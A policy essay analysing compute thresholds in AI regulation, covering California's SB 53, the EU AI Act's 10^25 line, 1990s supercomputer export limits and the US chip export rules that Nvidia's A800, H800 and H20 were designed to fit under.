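
C(t) = C0 / g^t

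A dangerous ability might first appear in a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. If the compute needed to reproduce it falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), a developer could do so after one year with 10^26 operations, which would no longer exceed California's line. It would take 3.3 × 10^25 operations after two years and 1.1 × 10^25 after three.

The result is sensitive to the value of g, which is an assumption. The compute needed for the ability would take about 19 months to fall to the line if efficiency doubled each year, and about eight months if it improved fivefold each year. In the LessWrong thread, Nesov guessed that new methods available in 2026 were worth roughly three times as much compute, but he was describing a particular set of improvements, not a yearly rate.

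By the same formula, cutting the threshold by a factor of ten delays the problem by log 10 / log g years, which is about 3.3 years if g is 2, 2.1 years if g is 3, and 1.4 years if g is 5. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 could be worthwhile, but the new threshold might still need revising within a few years.

The formula gives the least compute needed to match an old model, but leading developers don't necessarily aim for that. They often use the compute they save to train a stronger model, which keeps them above the line. A fixed threshold is therefore most likely to miss developers who are a year or two behind, as well as the leaders' smaller models.

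### When four duties fail together

Any single trigger will sometimes miss a dangerous model. Whether the other duties catch it depends on how closely their triggers are tied together. Suppose, for illustration, that four duties, such as export control, security, reporting and evaluation, each have a trigger that misses a dangerous model with probability 0.2.

If the four triggers fail independently, the chance that all of them miss the same model is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or one in 625. If all four duties share one trigger, the chance that they all fail together is 0.2, or one in five, which is 125 times as high. The expected number of duties that fail is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at the average would see no difference.

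Real triggers are often partly dependent. For example, four laws might use different tests but the same counting method. Suppose that a flaw in this method hides one dangerous model in ten from all four laws. For the remaining models, each trigger fails separately with probability 1/9. Each trigger's overall failure rate is then still 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that all four fail is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)^4 ≈ 0.1001

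Almost all of that risk comes from the shared flaw. Making the other parts of the four tests more varied would barely reduce it.

| Relationship between the triggers | All four duties apply | At least one fails | All four fail | Average number that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.0016 | 0.8 |
| Partly dependent | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Shared | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

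The table also shows an advantage of a shared trigger. The chance that at least one duty fails to apply to a dangerous model is 20 per cent with a shared trigger, compared with 59 per cent with independent triggers. A shared trigger therefore leaves fewer gaps, but its gaps are total rather than partial because all the duties fail to apply together.

Whether a shared trigger is worse than separate ones depends on how the duties work together. If each duty prevents a separate harm of about the same size, the expected damage is the same either way. If the duties are useful only as a set, a shared trigger is better, because all four apply 80 per cent of the time instead of 41 per cent. But if any one duty would be enough to alert the government to a dangerous model in time to act, a shared trigger is much worse, because all four duties are more likely to fail together. Incident reports, evaluations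 and export applications can all provide such an alert.

Setting different compute thresholds for the four duties would give only some of the benefit of independent triggers. If the four thresholds had chances of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35 of missing a dangerous model, the average would still be 0.2. Any model below the lowest threshold is also below the other three, so the chance that all four duties fail would be 0.05. That is a quarter of the risk with a shared threshold, but about 30 times the risk with independent triggers.

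Most of SB 53's duties come close to sharing one threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that California wrote the law partly to collect evidence for later rules, and treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions in putting the law into practice. When a capable model falls below the line, the state also loses the reports that could have shown that the line was too high, a loss the arithmetic leaves out. In their first yearly review of the definitions, officials will depend largely on voluntary disclosures, such as McCandlish's and OpenAI's, to learn about models below 10^26.

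### The dispute over a 10^25 line

Anthropic described the 10^26 threshold as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers, as IT之家 reported. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so more of its models would fall between the two thresholds.

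David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 that a 10^25 threshold would impose costs on smaller companies and independent developers, and that rich companies could absorb such costs more easily. He put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold, and argued that rules meant for the most advanced systems would also cover far weaker ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

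Sacks has a good point about a line based on compute alone. If the price of computing has kept falling at the same rate, the 10^25 training run that Heim and Koessler priced at $7 million in 2024 now costs closer to $3.5 million, which many startups could afford.

But Anthropic's proposal applies to large developers. If "large" means what it does in SB 53, a startup with less than $500 million in annual revenue would be exempt however much compute it used. SB 53 also counts a company as a frontier developer only if it used enough compute itself to cross the line, so a startup that adapted another company's large model with a small amount of extra training would not count. The objection would be much stronger against a bill with no size test or a very low one.

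Sacks's comparison with 10^27 also looks weaker after McCandlish's statement four days later. If developers trained some frontier models with less than 10^26 operations, a 10^25 line is less than ten times below those models, rather than the hundred times that Sacks's figure implies. Both figures can be right if the largest models use about 10^27 operations and strong models in the next tier use a tenth of that or less. Which comparison matters depends on whether the next tier is dangerous, which we can't determine from training compute.

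The burden on developers depends on which duties the line triggers. Publishing a short transparency report costs little, but securing models during training can cost a great deal. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported OpenAI's statement that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The same article quotes Darren Kimura, a chief executive who warned that OpenAI's competitors might not be able to absorb such costs. A 10^25 line for reporting alone would answer much of this objection, whereas attaching every duty to the lower line would strengthen Sacks's case.

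### Whether developers are avoiding the line

No public evidence shows that a developer has limited its compute to stay outside SB 53. McCandlish attributed Anthropic's low compute totals to efficiency, and the company has asked for a threshold that would cover more of its models. A developer trying to avoid regulation would have little reason to ask for that.

SB 53 also gives developers little incentive to stay below the line. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. The maximum penalty, which applies only to large developers, is $1 million per violation, while Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million. Few companies would accept a weaker model to avoid such light duties. The incentive would grow if Congress or the states tied annual audits or a power to halt development to the same threshold.

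Outsiders would struggle to tell whether developers are keeping training compute below 10^26 operations to avoid the law. They would need compute totals for many models to see whether an unusual number fell just short of the threshold. As long as developers keep those totals secret, outsiders can't distinguish a company that is holding back from one that has become more efficient.

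## The European Union's 10^25 line

The threshold that Anthropic recommends for large developers, 10^25 operations, has been part of European law since the AI Act came into force in August 2024. The European threshold is easier to correct than California's because a developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, can classify models below it as posing systemic risk.

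### How the Act classifies a model

The Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model also enters the class if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

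The law treats training compute only as evidence of high-impact capabilities, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total before the main training run starts, so the Commission may receive a notification before the model exists.

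A developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot seek an exemption by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of what the law requires.

Developers of new models just above 10^25 should find it easier to win an exemption each year, because their models are compared with "the most advanced models", which keep improving. But according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, developers make this argument when they notify the Commission, and the Act provides for later reassessment only for models that the Commission itself designated. The developer of a model that was at the frontier when notified therefore has no obvious way to get it exempted once it has become ordinary.

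The Commission can designate models below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, lists the criteria it must consider: number of parameters, training data, compute, kinds of input and output, test results (along with the model's autonomy and tools), reach among businesses, and number of registered end users. The law presumes a high impact on the European market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A small but capable model could qualify on these criteria, as could a widely used one. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

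The Commission has to know about a model before it can designate it, and a lower threshold helps with this. The Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of such models must keep technical documentation and provide it on request. However, the Act exempts many open-source models from this duty unless they pose systemic risk, so the Commission is entitled to less information about some of the models that are easiest to copy and modify.

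### Four duties that begin together

Classification brings in four duties at once. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the provision on evaluation, risk and incidents, and the Commission's guidelines describe the cybersecurity duty:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use.
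- Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that implements these rules.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Some of these rules go further than California's. The AI Office counts a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, as a reportable incident, while SB 53 counts one only if someone dies or is injured.

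All four duties depend on one classification, so they are as tightly coupled as those in SB 53. The provider of a capable model below 10^25 has none of these duties until the Commission designates the model, and then has all four. If the Commission is unsure about a model, it cannot use designation to require only incident reports from the provider.

### What counts towards the total

The guidelines settle several questions that SB 53 leaves open. Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. If a developer generates 100 pieces of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

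Developers do not have to count compute used for safety evaluations, failed experiments or generating publicly available synthetic data. They can also leave out compute used to train reward models and the larger "parent" models used in distillation. Suppose a company uses 10^26 operations to train a parent model, 10^24 to generate private training data with it, and 4 × 10^24 to train a smaller model on that data. The smaller model's counted total is 5 × 10^24, half the European threshold.

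It is less certain whether that model escapes the duties. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A small distilled model might therefore share the original's classification if the same company made both. A competitor that distilled the original would have a stronger case that its model was new.

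Estimates can be off by 30 per cent. A developer who honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 could have a true total of 1.04 × 10^25, just over the line, without having done anything wrong. That tolerance is reasonable for a figure that developers must produce before training, but it makes small differences near the threshold meaningless.

When one company modifies another's model, the Commission generally treats it as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 10^25. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it must use a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. A modifier can therefore come under the law at a lower amount of compute if the original developer keeps its figure secret.

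The Commission acknowledges that few modifications use as much as a third of the original model's compute. A company that used 1 per cent to remove a model's safeguards would be far below that threshold, but the Commission could still hold it responsible, because the one-third rule is only an indicator of whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

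### How many models the line will cover

A fixed line covers more models as computing gets cheaper and developers spend more on it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028 developers will have released a median of 165 models above 10^25 operations (90 per cent interval: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148).

They began with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This figure averages 3.4, from a detailed forecast of chip supply, and 6.3, the historical growth in training compute, with three times as much weight on the forecast. They assumed that 40 per cent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for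 example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 per cent of training compute. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying the growth rate, the division between sizes and the share taken by the largest run.

The table gives the medians from Kumar and Manning, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. The last column counts only models released in that year, while the other two are running totals.

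| Year | Total above 10^25 | Total above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

These totals are not forecasts of how many models the AI Act will cover. They include models that developers may never offer in Europe and video generators that may not count as general-purpose. They leave out modified models, and they draw on a database of notable models that misses many smaller ones. When Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within their intervals, but they had fitted the method to data that included those years, which weakens the test.

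A separate forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), estimated that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from about 10 to 80. The two forecasts roughly agree, but both rely on Epoch AI's database, so errors in it could affect both.

There is no precise current count of models above the line. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates were above 10^25, and another 22 that are probably below it but might not be. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the true number is now almost certainly higher. Many of the estimates are rough. When Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores for models whose real totals were known, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. McCandlish's remark that outsiders overestimate Anthropic's compute suggests that some of the 33 may be below the line. Article 52 requires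 the Commission to publish its own list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, although the Commission can protect trade secrets.

### A line that moves with the largest training run

Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far. A regulator could look up the largest run at the start of each quarter and cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. If the largest run had taken 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold for that quarter would be 5 × 10^25. This approach would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

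Part of the contrast arises because the figure of 165 includes every model released up to 2028. Going by the medians, about 48 new models would exceed 10^25 in 2028 alone, so the relative line would cover about a third as many new models that year, not a tenth. That would still greatly reduce a regulator's workload and keep it fairly steady.

The number stays steady only because the line rises while other developers catch up. If the largest run stopped growing, the line would stop too, and more models could cross it. The forecast's figures for 2024 illustrate this. Kumar and Manning put that year's largest run at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, below the 5 × 10^25 of 2023's largest, and their simulation produced 31 new models within a factor of ten, about twice the number in later years. If the largest run stayed at 5 × 10^26, a developer that now uses 2 × 10^25 and doubles its compute every year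 would cross the line in about 16 months, even though it would be no closer to the frontier than its rivals had been before.

The cause of the stall also affects how many models are near the largest run. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, investment levels off and only one or two developers keep spending at the top level, which leaves about three new models a year in that group. A shortage of money could therefore shrink the group, while a technical limit that held back only the leaders would let it grow.

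A sudden jump causes the opposite problem, because one company's decision to train a very large model can exempt its competitors. Before Grok-3, the largest run in Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations, which would have put the relative line at 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26, so the line would have risen about ninefold. A model the size of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an estimated 3.4 × 10^25, would have gone from well above the line to below it without any change to the model.

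The relative line would not have solved the problem McCandlish described either. If Sacks is right that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a line at a tenth of the largest run would now be at about 10^26, the same as California's. A relative line keeps the number of covered models manageable, but it is still based on compute. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may want to keep secret.

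### Errors in both directions

A fixed line can be too low for some models and too high for others. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European line. It thinks OpenAI's later o4-mini is probably below 10^25 because it is small, even though it is much better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. Developers that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, after which the Act will apply in full to any models of GPT-4's generation still on the market.

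A simple example shows why moving the line does not fix this. If efficiency again improves threefold each year, a dangerous ability that first took 3 × 10^25 operations needs only 3.3 × 10^24 two years later, with the best methods. Now compare two models:

- An older model, trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, lacks the ability but is above the European line.
- A new model, trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, has the ability but is below the line.

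No single number separates dangerous models from harmless ones, because developers differ in how efficiently they use compute. Raising the line to 3 × 10^25 would exempt the older model, but it would also exempt new models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, which could well be dangerous. Lowering the line to 3 × 10^24 would cover the new model, but also many ordinary ones.

The AI Act's exceptions are a better answer in principle, since they let the Commission treat the two models differently. But while a developer above the line has a strong reason to gather evidence that its model is harmless, a developer below it has no reason to volunteer evidence that its model is dangerous, so the Commission has to find that evidence itself. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. If the forecast median of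 77 models above the line by the end of 2026 is about right, that is roughly two models per person, not counting any below the line.

### Whether the Commission has used its powers

The European Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025, but there is no official confirmation that it has designated one below the line. Its statement *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes receiving information from developers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them, but mentions no designations. The Commission said these dialogues would remain its first choice after August 2, 2026, when it gained the power to demand access to models, order safety measures, fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover and have models withdrawn.

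The threshold has not changed. The Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls it an "initial threshold" that should change over time. The Commission can raise or lower it without new legislation, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow only increases. The Commission can also add benchmarks or other indicators. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had called for one, and that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

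The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to make the AI rules simpler to apply. It left the 10^25 presumption unchanged, as the consolidated text of July 27 shows.

The hesitation is understandable, because developers plan training runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply. Tying four duties to one threshold makes the decision harder. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 to spare developers of ordinary models the cost of evaluations, it would also end incident reporting and cybersecurity duties for every model between the two thresholds, except those it designated individually. The legislature would probably have to amend the Act to keep the cheaper duties at 10^25 and move the expensive ones higher, since all four apply to the same class of models.

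## Chips designed to fit export limits

The United States has far more experience than the European Union in changing a threshold based on computing power. In the 1990s, the Commerce Department required a licence to export computers above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to countries such as China and Russia. The limit rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 190,000 in 2002 (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006).

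*Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, found that the government had revised the export limit seven times since 1993 and raised it nearly a thousandfold over eight years. At that pace, the limit doubled about every ten months. The table gives the limits for civilian buyers, but military buyers faced lower ones from 1996 to 2000.

| Year announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
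|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

### Why the limit kept rising

Ordinary computers kept catching up with the export limit. In August 2000, manufacturers expected computers with eight standard processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), to be widely on sale within months, so the government set the limit at 28,000. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit.

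The government was therefore setting the limit just above the performance of computers it thought it could no longer control. Defense officials told GAO that the government chose 190,000 MTOPS because of the market, not because of the military uses of such machines. Those uses were at least as dangerous as before. A 2001 Energy Department report concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be significantly useful to China's nuclear weapons designers. A year later, China could buy a machine rated at up to 19 times that figure without a licence.

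The market forecasts were sometimes wrong too. The White House justified the 2002 increase by naming ten companies it expected to soon sell 32-processor servers rated at about 190,000 MTOPS. When GAO contacted them that May, only one was making such a server.

Raising the limit in 2002 probably did little to change which computers China could buy. In 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 applications to export machines rated at 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved all but one. The government gave up mainly information and the power to set conditions, since a licence usually specified where a computer had to stay and how the buyer could use it. That power was weak in practice because China decided when American officials could inspect the machines. More than 700 checks were outstanding in January 2002.

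From 1998, Congress also required exporters to notify the government before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China, and required officials to check on the machine after delivery. In 1999 it made any increase in the notification threshold apply to the checks as well. A president who raised the threshold to reduce exporters' paperwork would therefore also end inspections for every machine between the old and new thresholds.

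### Clusters and the measure of 2006

Buyers could also get around the limit by linking computers that were each below it, because no single part needed a licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time.

Officials disagreed about how much this mattered. The State Department argued that clusters had made the limit unenforceable, while a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a stand-alone supercomputer. Each was partly right, because a cluster does well on a job that splits into independent pieces but much worse when the pieces have to keep exchanging data over slow connections.

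MTOPS also ranked machines badly. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out the time taken to fetch data from memory. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), it greatly overstated the performance of systems built from ordinary processors compared with true supercomputers. Exporters sometimes needed a manufacturer's confidential design details to calculate it, and even then experts could disagree on the result.

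In April 2006 the Bureau replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance". To calculate it, an exporter adds up how many 64-bit calculations all the processors can perform per second, then multiplies by 0.9 for the vector processors used in some supercomputers or 0.3 for any other kind. Exporters can usually do this from public sales literature, and the government can audit the result.

The new formula largely excluded clusters. If a buyer puts 4,096 ordinary processors of the same speed in four-processor servers and joins the servers by Ethernet, a standard office network, the formula counts only one server and gives 0.00624 trillion weighted operations per second. If Cray joins the same processors with its own high-speed network, the formula counts them all and gives about 6.4 trillion, more than a thousand times as much. This concentrated the controls on machines that few companies could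 build, but it left a lot of computing power uncounted.

The formula also excludes any processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic. That made sense for scientific simulation, but developers train AI models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so the government needed a different measure to control AI chips. Exporters of controlled computers still had to state the 2006 figure on licence applications in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade regulations.

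### The 2022 rule and the A800

That measure came in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send an advanced chip to China, and officials would normally refuse one. A chip had to meet two conditions to be covered:

- Its processing performance was at least 4,800. This figure is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.
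- It could exchange data with other chips, apart from memory chips, at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Multiplying operations per second by the number of bits accounts for precision, which SB 53 leaves open. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, and both give a score of 4,992. The A100 also exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions.

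The rule covered only chips that exceeded both the processing performance and interconnect speed limits, so Nvidia had to reduce only one of them. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, which kept the A100's full processing performance but had a slower interconnect of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it made the H800 by cutting the interconnect speed of its more powerful H100 from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The table compares these chips with two later ones, using Nvidia's published specifications for the server versions.

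| Chip | Processing performance | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Export to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | Restricted since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
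| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

Interconnect speed matters because no single chip can hold or train a large model. Developers divide the work among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. If A100s spend 80 per cent of their time calculating and 20 per cent waiting for data from other chips, the waiting would take one and a half times as long on A800s, and training would take 10 per cent longer. If H100s split their time the same way, the waiting would take 2.25 times as long on H800s, and training would take 25 per cent longer. Engineers can reduce the delay by having chips calculate while the data is on its way.

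The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. To cope with the chips' slower connections, its engineers set aside part of each chip to handle communication and limited how many servers each piece of text had to pass through. By the usual formula, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold, yet the model was competitive with leading American models of the time.

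The A800 can be seen as the intended result of the rule or as a way to defeat it, depending on which of the rule's aims one considers. The Bureau wrote the rule partly to keep China from building supercomputers, and a chip with slow connections is less useful for that. Nvidia slowed the H800's connections too, and also cut its 64-bit performance to a small fraction of the H100's, which made it less useful for simulating nuclear weapons. But the Bureau also wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI for military use, and both chips kept nearly all the capabilities that matter for AI training. The H800's processing performance was more than three times the rule's threshold.

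The Bureau used the same definition to decide which computers containing such chips needed a licence, and which related software and design information did. Giving a chip slower connections therefore took the whole server outside these controls, provided that it contained no other restricted chip. The Bureau separately restricted many exports intended for Chinese supercomputers, whether or not the chips met the new definition, but only if the exporter knew where they would end up.

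### The 2023 revision and the H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the interconnect condition. That alone restricted the A800 and H800, since both scored above 4,800 on processing performance. The Bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* describes a second test, performance density, as a way to "preempt future workarounds".

Performance density is a chip's processing performance divided by its silicon area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern manufacturing processes. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, reported that the Bureau feared Chinese companies would buy many small chips in place of a few large ones. Under the revised rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence if its processing performance is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A small chip with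 a performance of 2,000 on 250 square millimetres has a density of 8, so it needs a licence. To bring the density below 5.92, its maker would have to spread the same performance over more than 338 square millimetres, which makes each unit of computing more expensive.

A lower pair of tests let the government monitor somewhat weaker data-centre chips that it did not want to ban outright. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping such chips if they had a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Officials then had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence.

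Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit beneath both sets of tests. Its processing performance of 2,368 is 1.3 per cent below the notification threshold of 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is below the threshold of 3.2. Nvidia could therefore sell it without a licence or a notification. For gaming chips, the main limit was still 4,800, which Nvidia's RTX 4090 exceeded. The company responded with the RTX 4090 D, which had 11 per cent fewer processing cores and scored about 4,700.

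The H20 is better evidence that a rule can work as intended. It has about 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance, so a developer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100. Training a model with 10^25 operations in 100 days would take about 2,900 H800s or 20,000 H20s, if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed. The H20s would also take up more space, use more electricity and be harder to keep running.

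However, the H20 was strong in areas that the revised rule did not limit. The Bureau no longer counted interconnect speed, so Nvidia could restore it to 900 gigabytes per second. The rule also did not limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its own memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 about 20 per cent more than the H100 had.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a model generates an answer. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the calculation. An H20 could read 70 gigabytes of weights about 57 times a second, and an H100 about 48 times. The H20 could therefore produce text for a single user slightly faster than the H100, even though it was supposed to be the inferior chip. It would be slower at reading long documents or serving many users at once, because those jobs need more calculation.

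This strength became more important after the Bureau wrote the rule. Models such as OpenAI's o1 write far more text for each answer than earlier models, and reinforcement learning requires models to generate huge amounts of text during training. The H20's specifications did not change, but AI developers increasingly wanted chips for the kind of work it did well. As a result, a limit on processing performance alone became a worse guide to how useful a chip was to them.

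### Policy since 2025

The government responded to the H20 without changing the published tests. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect speed or a combination of the two. Officials had explained that buyers might use such chips in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it as much as $5.5 billion, mostly for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

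This was closer to designation than to a threshold. The government could act quickly against a product that met every published limit, but Nvidia had designed the chip around those limits and had little warning that meeting them would no longer be enough. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences after all. In August President Trump said the company would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales, so China's access to the chip no longer depended only on its specification.

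In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, as well as the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance, more memory bandwidth and an equally fast interconnect, so these customers could potentially buy almost all the capability that had been left out of the H20.

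The Bureau put this into a rule in January 2026. Chips above the 2023 thresholds still need a licence, but officials now consider applications for China case by case if the chip's processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, a competitor to the H200, has a processing performance of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. In 2022 Nvidia designed a chip to fit the government's limits, but the 2026 limits are just above the specifications of chips that were already on the market, much as the computer limits were in 2000.

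The new rule addresses two weaknesses of the earlier ones by counting memory bandwidth and limiting quantity. For a given product, a company may not send China more than half the processing performance it sells to customers in the United States. A cap on quantity restricts clusters better than any limit on a single chip, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by getting more of them. But none of these specifications restricts a Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre abroad.

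### How a chip limit differs from a limit on training compute

Anyone could check from Nvidia's published figures that the A800 was below the 2022 limit and the H20 was below the 2023 limits. The 2022 rule required exporters to use the highest performance figure that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. A manufacturer has a commercial reason not to understate that figure, and a customer or laboratory can test the chip. The January 2026 rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test chips before they go to China.

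It is harder to tell whether a model was designed to fit a limit than whether a chip was, because developers usually keep a model's training total secret and nobody can recover it by testing the finished model. The H20 chip's score of 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400, is plain evidence that Nvidia designed it to fit the limit. A model trained with 9.87 × 10^25 operations would be just as close to California's threshold of 10^26, but outsiders would probably never learn the figure.

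Chip specifications are less dependable when the designer does not sell openly. A Chinese company that orders chips from a foreign factory has a strong incentive to understate what its design can do. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) dealt with this by presuming that certain advanced chips exceed the limit unless a trusted designer or packaging company provides evidence that they do not. Regulators could use a similar presumption for a developer that refuses to disclose its training compute.

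Training compute has the advantage of adding up across chips. A developer who replaces one H100 with seven H20s avoids a limit on individual chips, but the operations still count towards the training total.

Even when the government can see a workaround, it may not respond in time. The A800 was on sale for 11 months before the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its rule, and the H20 for more than a year before it needed a licence. Giving notice of a change makes the delay worse. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rejected requests for longer notice, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Buyers who got A800s and H800s before October 2023 could keep using them.

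## Benchmark scores and pretraining loss as shared limits

Limits on training compute, like limits on chips' processing performance, become less useful as the technology changes. Rules could instead use a measure closer to what a model can do. The main candidates are pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, and benchmark scores. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about whether loss could serve as an industry-wide limit.

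### How pretraining loss works

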